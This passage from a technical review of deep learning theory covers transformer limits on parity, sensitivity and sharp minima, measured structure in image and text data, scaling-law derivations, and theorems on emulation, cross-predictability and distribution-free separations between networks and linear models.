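*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how short a scratchpad can be in idealised transformers where every attention head reads exactly one position. For full parity, the scratchpad's length must grow in proportion to the input length. If the scratchpad is shorter, fixing a suitable part of the input determines every symbol in it, but the parity still depends on the remaining bits. A scratchpad of meaningless dots would have to grow faster than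 any polynomial in the input length.

These theorems are about expressiveness, but ordinary trained transformers behaved similarly. On inputs of up to 500 bits, they succeeded when the training data included about every third running parity or more, and did worse with fewer. Dots helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the input bits.

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty of parity differently, using *average sensitivity*, the number of single-bit flips that change the label, averaged over inputs. This measure considers one flip at a time, unlike the noise sensitivity used for hierarchical functions. Average sensitivity is 1 for a label that copies the first bit, about √d for a majority vote, and d for full parity.

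Transformers have trouble computing functions that depend on every input bit because attention averages over positions, so changing one bit of a length-d input changes an average by only about 1/d. They can amplify small differences through *layer normalisation*, which divides a vector of activations by its standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin prove that for full parity, either this amplification or the size of the weights must grow with d. For functions with an average sensitivity of around √d or less, their bound requires no such growth.

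Strong amplification makes the solution fragile. Let T_θ(x) = ±1 be the output of a transformer with weights θ, and let Δ be a random change of length ρ to these weights. If the transformer is wide enough compared with its depth, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{d\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big]\;\ge\;\liminf_{d\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_d(T_\theta)}{d}-\delta,$$

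where as_d is the average sensitivity and δ shrinks exponentially with the width. For full parity the right side is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. However small the change to the weights, it ruins the solution on long enough inputs. Solutions therefore exist, but only in extremely sharp minima of the loss.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and compared those that converged. The minima grew sharper with input length for parity, but sharpness stayed far lower for the tasks of computing the majority, the first bit and the mean. On 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero. With a scratchpad of running parities, which keeps the sensitivity of each step bounded, the minima stayed flat even for about 300 bits.

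Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path of training. It also applies only in the limit of long inputs, and only to transformers that attend in both directions. Low sensitivity also does not imply that a target is easy to learn. The parity of about log d hidden bits has an average sensitivity of only log d, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The parity's globality degree still grows, however, and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues expect regular transformers to fail on it.

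### Opposite predictions for full parity

Amiri and colleagues point out that the two accounts agree on the cycle task but disagree on full parity. The token counts give the number of inputs equal to −1, which determines the label. Full parity therefore has the lowest possible globality degree, although its sensitivity is the highest possible.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues accept this consequence and expect some regular transformer to learn full parity. If a transformer mostly ignores position, its first layer averages all the inputs. The average has only d + 1 possible values, and the later layers could memorise the right answer for each. The sensitivity account predicts that this solution will be very hard to learn on long inputs, because neighbouring values of the average differ by only 2/d and require opposite answers.

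For fully connected networks, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues would leave token counts out of the definition of globality degree, which gives full parity a degree of d. This is consistent with the failure to learn full parity from Gaussian initial weights, but not with the success from ±1 initial weights.

### A test of seven theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories on 19 types of task, including parity, majority, retrieval from a list, binary addition, bracket matching and graph problems. Six of the theories concern what transformers can express, and the seventh, the sensitivity account, concerns what they can learn. For each theory, the researchers worked out which tasks should be easy and which should be hard, proving new results where the literature had none.

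In their main experiment, they trained a causal transformer with four layers and a width of 256, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Input sizes ranged from 8 to 256, and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs scored above 90% at the largest input size, on a scale where chance is 0%. The table compares these results with the predictions.

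| Theory | Tasks it predicts to be easy | "Hard" predictions correct | "Easy" predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | patterns that need order but no periodic counting | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC⁰ | shallow circuits that can also count | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier symbols | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
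| MPC | a few rounds of messages between machines | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | little information passed from earlier to later tokens | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity that grows more slowly than d | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Of the 40 predictions that a task would be hard, 34 were correct (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 predictions that a task would be easy (57%). Part of this gap arises because the transformer failed on 11 of the 19 tasks, so always predicting "hard" would have been right 58% of the time. But we would also expect such a gap from theories of expressiveness, because they do not cover failures of optimisation.

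No theory fits all the results. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO model attention as reading selected positions, so they wrongly predict that majority is hard. C-RASP fits the most results, but it can only average over earlier positions, so it wrongly predicts that transformers cannot learn to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it.

The networks failed to learn parity even on the training data. With 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although there are only 256 distinct 8-bit strings. A shortage of data cannot explain this, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation and think the sensitivity account is closest to the right mechanism.

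That account is incomplete, because its theorem describes the limit of long inputs and 8 bits is very short. Hahn and Rofin's own transformers fitted 25-bit parity in 39 runs, so the failure at 8 bits probably also depends on details of the architecture or training, such as causal attention. The globality conjecture concerns transformers that attend in both directions, so the failure of a causal transformer does not refute it.

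Altabaa and colleagues mention the conjecture but do not test it, and their 90% threshold would be too strict for a test. In one task that their transformer failed to learn, the input contains a list of bits and two or three indices, and the label is the parity of the bits at those indices. When there are two indices, they sometimes point to exactly two given list entries, so these four parts of the input together carry information of order 1/d² about the label. The globality degree is therefore at most 4 in that case, but this implies at best a small advantage over guessing.

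The transformer also could not learn to report whether a given edge exists in a graph when the training labels gave only the final answer, but it succeeded with supervision on every edge.

### Small networks and pretrained models

Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, with a description and three solved examples in each prompt. Without written reasoning, none of the models solved majority or retrieval by index at an input size of 128, although the small transformer had learned both from scratch. The pretrained models did solve the edge task, which the small transformer had failed. Pretrained models are trained on different data and with different procedures, so theories of small networks trained from scratch do not predict well which tasks they can or cannot solve.

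Written reasoning removed most of the failures. When GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, could reason first, it solved most of the task settings up to size 128, including parity. It did not solve binary addition, one version of the retrieval task, or bracket matching. The researchers blame the answer format for the bracket matching result.

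## What has been measured in images, audio and text

Researchers can test whether real data have the properties that the proofs assume. The weakest evidence is that a property is present. Stronger evidence is that accuracy falls when researchers destroy the property, which suggests that training relies on it. A dash in the table means that no such experiment accompanies the measurement. The strongest evidence would be that the data satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly, so that its guarantee applies. No property in the table meets this standard.

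| Property | Present in real data | Accuracy falls without it | Assumption holds exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entanglement | speech has less than shuffled speech | yes, but shuffling destroys other structure too | not shown |
| Few dimensions | partly, in small images | – | no |
| Limited variety of patches | yes, in photographs | – | not shown for the labels |
| Layers of rules | indirect signs in images and text | only in synthetic data | no |
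| Gaussian inputs | approximately, in images | – | no |
| Power-law correlations | yes, in text, over tens of tokens | – | no theorem, only a scaling argument |

The leap and the generative exponent are not in the table because they are defined only for idealised inputs, such as independent bits or Gaussian vectors, and not for real data such as a collection of photographs.

### The dimension of image data

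Kiani and colleagues estimated the dimension of MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), three collections of small greyscale images. For each collection, they trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They made many slightly noisy copies of an image and recorded the direction in which the model would move each copy to remove the noise. These directions point back towards the data manifold, so they are perpendicular to it. Subtracting the number of independent perpendicular directions from the number of pixels gives the manifold's dimension near that image.

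The method was fairly accurate on spheres of known dimension. It estimated 47 dimensions for a 50-dimensional sphere in a 100-dimensional space, and 82 for a 90-dimensional one. The table shows the average estimates for the images at two sizes, and the range across the ten classes at the larger size.

| Collection | 12 × 12 pixels | 28 × 28 pixels | Range across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 97 | 66–120 |
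| KMNIST | 53 | 169 | 128–205 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40 | 299 | 125–596 |

All the average dimensions are well below the number of pixels (144 for the smaller images and 784 for the larger ones). However, the positive theorem for manifolds requires a single dimension that stays fixed as the number of pixels grows. In these measurements, dimension varies within a dataset, and images of pullovers in Fashion-MNIST have almost five times the dimension of images of trainers. Dimension also grows with image size. From the smaller images to the larger, the number of pixels grows by a factor of 5.4, while the dimension grows by a factor of about 3 for MNIST and KMNIST and 7.5 for Fashion-MNIST. Kiani and colleagues see limited evidence in some collections that dimension grows more slowly than image size, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it levels off.

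They conclude that real data probably belong to an intermediate, "potentially learnable" regime that neither of their theorems covers. They did not measure the volume or reach of these manifolds, although their theorems depend on both.

The positive theorem would not explain why networks learn these images even if it applied, because the number of examples its interpolation method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. If each dimension only doubled this number, 97 dimensions would multiply it by about 10²⁹, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images.

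Dimension estimates also depend on the method. Cagnetta and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet, roughly half the figure for MNIST, even though photographs vary far more than handwritten digits.

### Images that are "Gaussian enough"

Natural images are not Gaussian, but a theory for Gaussian inputs may still predict how well a learner does on them. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) tested this for kernel regression, which learns with fixed features. The theory uses the covariance matrix of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target to predict the test error for any number of training examples.

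The theory relies on an approximation proved only for Gaussian data. The approximation often works well on real images too, and it was used to predict learning curves on ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m (generated images that imitate CIFAR-10). Fully connected networks that learn their own features also learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

These results suggest that a false assumption about a data set can still lead to accurate predictions. But they include learning curves only for kernel methods, so they do not explain what deep networks gain on images by learning features.

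### A rule of thumb for CIFAR-10

Cagnetta and colleagues applied the Random Hierarchy Model's estimate of Cm^L training examples to CIFAR-10, which has C = 10 classes. With L = 3 levels and m = 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, which they considered reasonable, the estimate is about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. They describe this as comparable to what modern architectures need, based on training a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on subsets of CIFAR-10.

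This agreement is weak evidence because m and L were chosen rather than measured. With L = 2, the same range of m gives about 250 to 2,250 examples, and with L = 4 it gives about 6,000 to 500,000. Many choices of m and L would look plausible, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

Diffusion models provide more direct evidence of layered structure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image or a text and then removes it, producing a changed version. If the data are hierarchical, hidden symbols high in the tree should change at a critical noise level. Each of these symbols affects many visible parts, so distant parts should change together. This pattern appeared in both images and text. It indicates that the inputs have a layered structure, but not that the labels depend on that structure in the way the learnability proofs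 require.

### Rare rules and gradual learning

A network trained on data from the original Random Hierarchy Model has a high test error until the training set is large enough, and then the error drops sharply, whereas on real data it usually falls gradually, as a power of the number of training examples.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some rules rarer than others, as some words are rarer than others. At one level of the hierarchy, the kth most common rule has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant. A network needs more examples to learn the rarer rules. For classification, the test error eventually falls as

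$$n^{-a/(1+a)},$$

where n is the number of training examples. With a = 1, four times as many examples halve the error. The number of levels does not affect this exponent, but it determines how much data the network needs before the power law begins.

When a network instead predicts the last symbol of a string from the earlier ones, the frequencies of the rules no longer affect the exponent. With more data, the network can detect correlations over longer distances and so use more of the preceding context. With v symbols per level and groups of s symbols, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as n to the power −ln(v^(s−1)/m)/(2 ln m). For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, this exponent is −1/3. Convolutional networks matched the prediction for classification and transformers matched the prediction for the last symbol, but all the experiments used synthetic data.

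### Predicting scaling laws from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the idea of a growing context to real text. A *scaling law* describes how a model's loss falls as its size, computing power or training data increases. Their theory covers the case where only the amount of data limits performance, and it uses two properties of the text:

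- *Correlation between tokens.* For each distance k, a matrix records how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs k positions apart than it would by chance. The largest singular value of this matrix falls roughly as k^(−β).
- *Uncertainty about the next token.* The entropy of the next token, given the previous k tokens, approaches its limit roughly as k^(−γ).

With n training tokens, sampling noise in the matrix is about 1/√n. The model can therefore detect correlations up to a distance k\* at which

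$$(k^\star)^{-\beta}\approx n^{-1/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k^\star\approx n^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this distance, its remaining excess loss comes from the context beyond it:

$$\text{excess loss}\approx (k^\star)^{-\gamma}\approx n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The researchers measured both exponents on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

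| Corpus | β | γ | Predicted scaling exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 40 times as much |
| WikiText-103 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times as much |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text, and the loss fell at rates consistent with these predictions. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling by powers of k whose exponents depend only on β and γ, and the curves approximately did so on both corpora. This is a stricter test than a single slope because it involves many curves at once.

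The researchers measured β more directly than γ. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, but longer contexts are too numerous to count, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. They therefore estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, so the prediction for transformers depends partly on measurements of transformers. But γ describes how the loss varies with context length, not with the amount of data, and models with other architectures gave similar results.

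The power laws are also approximate. In WikiText-103, correlations decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that, and the researchers used only the first rate. Their largest training sets made correlations detectable over only a few tens of tokens. Large language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and the researchers leave open whether the theory extends to them.

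Whether a model quickly learns to use the context within k\*, as the prediction assumes, depends on its architecture. The researchers checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories and found that the relevant part of the loss fell faster than the overall scaling law. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. Convolutional networks can do better than the predicted exponent on some synthetic hierarchies, because they reuse what they learn at one position at every other position.

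Power laws in the data may not be necessary for a power-law learning curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Barkeshli and colleagues that found power-law scaling on synthetic data, such as random walks on graphs, that have no explicit power laws. A scaling law alone is therefore not evidence that the data contain power laws.

### Random clusters as a model of natural data

*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) combines several properties of natural data in one model. Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when points on a grid are filled at random. In the model, the filled points are the possible inputs. At a critical density, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so there are many small clusters and a few very large ones. On a high-dimensional grid, each large cluster is a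 branching fractal of dimension 4, whose parts resemble the whole.

To add a hierarchy, Brill and Carlson build each cluster by joining its points in random order. Whenever two pieces merge, they give all the points in the merged piece a shared hidden variable with a random value. A point's label is the sum of its hidden variables, rescaled by the square root of their number. This hierarchy is like a classification of animals into groups and subgroups, whereas the Random Hierarchy Model describes how parts form a whole.

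The model thus reproduces sparsity, power laws, low dimension, self-similarity and one kind of hierarchy. Brill and Carlson tested it with a fully connected network on one cluster of 200,000 points and on a data set of 2 million points in many clusters, from which they removed the smallest clusters. The table shows what share of the variation in the labels each method explained.

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
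|---|---|---|
| Regularised linear regression | 51% | 39% |
| Copying the label of the nearest point | 94% | 86% |
| Neural network | 94% | 88% |

Brill and Carlson also fitted linear functions that predict the hidden variables from the network's activations. These predictions were more accurate than linear predictions from the raw inputs, so training had made the hidden variables easier to read out. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that only interventions on the network could confirm specific explanations of how it works. They found no sign that the network builds up the hierarchy layer by layer.

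These tests do not show that natural data resemble percolation clusters. The exponent of 5/2 and the dimension of 4 come from the theory, not from a fit to real data. The estimated dimension of MNIST is about 24 times as large. Copying the nearest label works about as well as the network, so the task does not show why a learner would need to discover the hierarchy. Brill and Carlson list other differences from real data, including the random placement of the inputs and the lack of features made up of parts.

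### The search for a few sufficient statistics

Simon and colleagues point out that many kinds of images and audio share power-law spectra, sparsity and structure at several scales. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and researchers often model both images and text as hierarchies. Simon and colleagues think these shared properties partly explain why one training method works on such different data.

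They ask what a theory that could capture natural data would look like. They suggest that models often seem to get their learning signal from "a small set of sufficient statistics", meaning a few summary measurements that determine what the model learns. They leave open which statistics these are and whether the statistics differ between models or stages of training. They also ask whether a model of the data with a few fitted parameters could describe the relevant structure.

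For kernel regression on images, the covariance matrix and the polynomial decomposition of the target are often enough to predict the test error. For transformers trained on limited text, β and γ predict how fast the loss falls, but not its value. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling exponents as a separate open problem because no existing theory does so reliably across realistic settings.

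## Why a general necessary condition is hard to state

Each necessary condition found so far applies to a particular type of network and training method. The merged-staircase property concerns SGD on the order of d fresh examples, the sample requirement predicted by the information exponent no longer applies when training reuses examples, and the globality conjecture covers only regular transformers. A general condition would have to hold for every distribution that any neural network can learn. Several arguments, of varying strength, suggest that such a condition would be either uninformative or unattainable.

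### Networks that emulate other algorithms

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon prove that if some algorithm can learn a family of targets in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then a suitable network of polynomial size reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The starting weights do not depend on which target in the family produced the labels.

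An algorithm that reads examples one by one keeps a memory and updates it after each example. The network stores this memory in some of its weights, and the rest of the network acts as a circuit that computes the update. The network is designed so that the gradient step on each example applies this update to the memory weights. For parity, the memory could hold the equations that Gaussian elimination has processed so far. After training, the circuit uses the memory to label new inputs.

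The construction tolerates noise of up to 1/(d²t) in each weight at each of t training steps, which is 10⁻⁸ for d = 100 and t = 10,000. A single starting network can work for every family that is learnable within a given polynomial limit on examples and time.

A condition that is necessary for any network to learn must hold for everything that is efficiently learnable. Finding a sharp condition means finding the limits of efficient learning in general, which involves famous open problems. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits any training set whose labels come from a small circuit. An unconditional proof that small circuits are hard to learn would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. This is why hardness results for all efficient algorithms rely on cryptographic or similar assumptions.

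The argument rules out only necessary conditions meant to hold for every network. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use SGD to emulate a learning algorithm instead of running the algorithm directly, and ordinary training doesn't start from weights that encode a program. Abbe and Sandon conclude that negative results about deep learning need further constraints, such as limits on the starting weights or gradients.

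### Batch size and precision

Emulation works because a gradient can reveal an individual example. If a linear unit w·x starts with zero weights, one gradient step with the squared loss on the example (x, y) makes the weights proportional to yx, the input multiplied by its label. After a step on a batch of B examples, the weights are proportional to the average of yx over the batch, so each example contributes only a 1/B share.

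Whether this share remains visible depends on the gradient's precision ρ. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD with batch size B can emulate any algorithm that learns from examples if Bρ is small enough. If Bρ² is large enough, SGD can learn only what SQ algorithms can, because rounding hides the sampling error of about 1/√B and leaves only the average. For batches of 10,000, the first case requires ρ below about 0.0001 and the second requires ρ above about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

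Single-precision arithmetic has relative errors of around 10⁻⁷, which is precise enough for the first case at ordinary batch sizes. Rounding alone therefore does not explain why ordinary networks fail on parity. Their random starting weights also do not contain a program that could use individual examples.

For noisy gradient descent with large batches, a necessary condition does exist that holds for every architecture and every choice of starting weights. Abbe and Sandon define the *cross-predictability* of a family as the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets:

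$$\mathrm{CP}=\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)h'(x)]\big)^2\Big].$$

If both labels are equally common and the noise has standard deviation σ, the accuracy after training is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1B+\mathrm{CP}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

J adds up the lengths of the average gradient steps that the same network would take on coin-flip labels. It is polynomial if the network's size, the number of steps and the other settings are. Training therefore fails if the batches are large enough and the cross-predictability shrinks faster than any polynomial. For products of k randomly chosen bits, the cross-predictability is one over the number of ways to choose the bits, so gradient descent with such batches can learn these products only if k stays bounded as d grows. The bound is useless when B = 1, which is consistent with the emulation theorem.

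Whether SGD succeeds can also depend on how many weights each step changes. With one example per step and limited memory per weight, SGD fails on random parities if each step changes far fewer than d/log d weights. A suitably designed network can succeed if each step changes on the order of d weights.

### Starting with the answer

Cross-predictability describes a family of targets rather than a single distribution because a designer who knows the target can start the network with the right weights, so it needs no training. Such weights exist for any function of bits that a computer can evaluate in T steps, provided the network has size about T².

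A network with 51 hidden ReLU units can compute the parity of the first 50 of 100 uniform bits exactly, so if it starts with the right weights, it is perfectly accurate before any training. The same is true of every distribution whose target a small network can compute. Unless the starting weights are restricted, a necessary condition for learnability stated for single distributions therefore can't exclude any of these distributions.

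One solution is to choose the 50 inputs at random after the designer has fixed the starting weights. There are about 10²⁹ possible subsets, and their parities are uncorrelated, so no starting weights can help with more than a tiny fraction of them.

The symmetry argument used for initial alignment shows that noisy gradient descent also fails on the parity of the first 50 bits if the network is fully connected and its starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. The argument does not extend to the parity of all 100 bits, where success depends on which distribution the starting weights come from.

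Symmetry also makes the lower bound depend on the architecture. A one-dimensional convolutional network might treat only shifted versions of the target alike, and an input with 100 positions has at most 100 shifts. Even if all 100 versions are uncorrelated, the cross-predictability is 0.01 and its fourth root is about 0.32, so the bound is too weak to rule out learning. The network may still fail to learn the parity, but proving that would require a different argument.

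### The size of the network that the data require

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of training examples to the size of the smallest network that can express the distribution. It studies networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and assumes that training finds a global minimum of the cross-entropy loss on the training set. Its theorems therefore concern generalisation and assume that optimisation succeeds.

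Let R₀ be a width at which some network labels the whole distribution correctly with a fixed margin. For a fixed number of features, training a network of width of order R₀ on order R₀² examples guarantees high accuracy. The guarantee also holds for much wider networks, including those with more weights than examples.

Yu and colleagues prove that learning some distributions expressible by a ReLU network of width R₀ requires at least on the order of dR₀ examples. The bound comes from the VC dimension of these networks, which is of order dR₀.

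The theorem guarantees only that at least one network minimising the training loss generalises poorly when there are too few examples, so gradient descent might find a better one. The paper's informal summary is stronger, because it covers every network that minimises the training loss. The distributions in the theorem are also specially chosen.

Their bound for every distribution with a gap between the two classes is much weaker. Suppose that no ReLU network of width R₀ has an error below ε, where R₀ is at least 2^(d+1). Then some network that minimises the training loss has an error of at least ε if the number of examples satisfies

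$$n\le\frac{(d+1)\,R_0^{1/(d+1)}}{e}.$$

With 10 features and R₀ = 10¹¹, this rules out only training sets of up to 40 examples.

The network size needed to represent the labels also depends on the activation function, so it is not a property of the data alone. Yu and colleagues place d equally likely points at regular intervals along the diagonal of a d-dimensional cube and give them alternating labels. For d = 1000, a ReLU network needs a width of at least 500, and with 100 examples some network that minimises the training loss is at most 70% accurate. If the activation is sin(πz), one hidden unit can express the same labels. About 31 examples are enough to give a 99% probability that every network of width 2 or more that minimises the training loss is perfectly accurate.

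A small representation is not enough for learning either. Gradient training can fail to learn parity, even though a small network can represent it. Even exactly minimising the training loss can miss a good small network. Yu and colleagues show that, for some distributions, a network of a certain width can be 99% accurate, but every network of that width that minimises the loss on a large training set is at most 60% accurate. The loss is lowest when the small network fits a few outliers, which makes it less accurate on the rest of the distribution.

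### Checking a condition on data

Even a correct condition has limited practical use if nobody can check it from a sample, and exact assumptions about the inputs are usually impossible to verify. Suppose a theorem requires inputs of 100 independent fair bits, but the data come from a random list of 2⁶⁰ strings of that length. A million examples almost certainly contain no repeated string, and without repeats they look just like samples of fair bits.

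This may be harmless if the proof uses only simple statistics that a sample can estimate. But even then the search can take a lot of computation. Checking whether any six of 1,000 tokens together carry information about the label would require examining about 10¹⁵ sets.

Researchers study this problem as *testable learning*. A testable learner must accept data that have the required property, but it may reject other data. Whenever it accepts, it must output a predictor nearly as good as the best one in the class. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) considers learners that can choose inputs and ask for their labels. It proves that many of those that use the labels only through averages have no efficient testable version. A learner that is efficient under an assumption about the distribution can therefore become inefficient if it must also check that assumption reliably.

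Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove a related result, that training and test error can fail to distinguish a stable trained network from an unstable one. They construct distributions for which some network makes no errors on the training or test data, yet tiny changes to nearly half of these inputs flip its output. Another network with the same architecture and arbitrarily close weights also makes no errors but is stable. The unstable network's decision boundary passes very close to many of the inputs without misclassifying any of them.

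Testing stability on the available examples does not fully solve this. In another construction by Bastounis and colleagues, a new input is unstable with probability k/2^(d+1), where k depends on the distribution. With d = 20 and k = 100, there is a 62% chance that all examples in a set of 10,000 appear stable. They conclude that reducing this risk requires data sets exponentially large in d. But an instability that is easily missed in 10,000 examples is also rare, affecting about one input in 21,000 here.

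Their theorem is about whether a trained network is robust, not whether a distribution is learnable, so it supports the concern about checking conditions only by analogy. It is easy to check whether a particular network has learned a distribution, because its accuracy on 10,000 fresh examples is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. This test can confirm that training succeeded, but it does not identify the property of the data that made success possible.

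### Does the advantage of networks depend on the input distribution?

A condition would be simpler to state if it depended only on the class of targets and not on the inputs. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether a linear model can also learn anything that a network can learn under every input distribution.

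The formal version of the question uses *dimension complexity*, the smallest number of fixed features such that every target in the class is the sign of a weighted sum of those features. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states the question exactly. Suppose SGD trains a fully connected ReLU network with P weights for T steps and reaches expected error below 1/4 for every input distribution and every target in the class. Is the dimension complexity then at most a constant times TP? A second version replaces SGD with SQ algorithms, and TP with the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance.

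If the answer were yes, low dimension complexity would be necessary for learning under every distribution, and any large advantage of networks over linear models would have to come from the inputs. The question has to exclude specially designed networks, because a network that emulates Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently even though their dimension complexity is exponential in d.

An earlier theorem suggested that the answer is yes. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) considers SGD with batches large enough, given its precision, that it is no more powerful than SQ algorithms. If such SGD learns a class under every input distribution, then for any distribution over targets in the class, a weighted sum of random features can approximate a randomly drawn target with 99% probability. The number of features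 is polynomial in the number of steps, the number of weights and the inverse of the precision. This does not bound dimension complexity, which requires the same features to represent every target exactly.

Parity shows how much the input distribution can matter. When the label is the parity of a subset of ten input bits and all the bits are uniform, no single bit is correlated with the label. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 0.9, each bit in the subset has a covariance of about 0.05 with the label, and the other bits have none. A few thousand examples are then enough to identify the subset.

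In September 2026, Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* showed that the answer to the SQ version is no. In Patel's class, the input consists of m blocks of m² bits, so d = m³. Each block has a hidden requirement that some of its bits take particular values, and the label is +1 if at least one block meets its requirement. The dimension complexity of this class is at least exponential in m.

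The SQ learner works on one block at a time. If the two labels are about equally common, some block meets its requirement on at least a fraction 1/(3m) of the inputs. Predicting +1 exactly when that block meets its requirement is never wrong on a negative example, and its accuracy is at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). The learner can find a rule that is nearly as good. Since this works under every input distribution, boosting can combine such weak rules into an accurate predictor.

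To find the rule, Patel uses an algorithm from *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025). On N bits, its running time is exponential in about N^(1/3), compared with N^(1/2) for the best earlier method. Each block has N = m² bits, so the earlier method would have taken about 2^m steps, no better than the bound on dimension complexity. The new one takes about 2^(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

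In October, Barzilai proved that gradient training can learn the same class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit's inputs are the bits of one block and their negations. Training takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the signs of the gradient, then runs SGD on the output weights. During the first step, random noise in the biases makes each hidden unit active on a random subset of the batch.

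To see why this helps, suppose a block of four bits must have 1 as its first bit and 0 as its third, and a unit happens to be active only on 1100 and 1001, which both meet this requirement. The gradient step raises the weight of every bit value that occurs in either example, which is every value except a first bit of 0 and a third bit of 1. After the step, the unit's input therefore falls by one for each part of the requirement that a new string violates, up to a small random term.

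In larger blocks, a few examples also leave some harmless values unseen, so the count is imprecise. Barzilai shows that combinations of many such units can correct for this. Useful units are rare, so the network must be very wide, but the total training time is at most

$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big)$$

for an expected error of ε. For large m, this is far less than the number of fixed features that a linear model needs. The network's design uses the known positions of the blocks, but this does not make the comparison unfair, since the linear model may also use any features tailored to the class.

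The theorem disproves a general principle, but the separation appears only at sizes too large for anyone to observe the advantage. If the unspecified constants equal 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on training time falls below 2^m only when m reaches several hundred million, and the input then has more than 10²⁵ bits.

Barzilai describes the result as settling the question of Feldman and colleagues. It settles the informal version, which asks about any natural network and gradient-based algorithm. The version in Zhang and colleagues specifies a fully connected network and SGD, whereas Barzilai's network has separate blocks, and its first training step uses added noise and only the signs of the gradient. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

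The proposed bound does hold under stronger restrictions. VALG, an AI system that Zhang and colleagues built for learning theory research, proved it for two-layer ReLU networks without biases, assuming that every target changes sign when all inputs do and that the expected error is below 1/(2(d + 1)). Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference between such a network's outputs at x and −x is a linear function of x. So if the network learns these targets this accurately under every distribution, each target must be the sign of a weighted sum of the original inputs.
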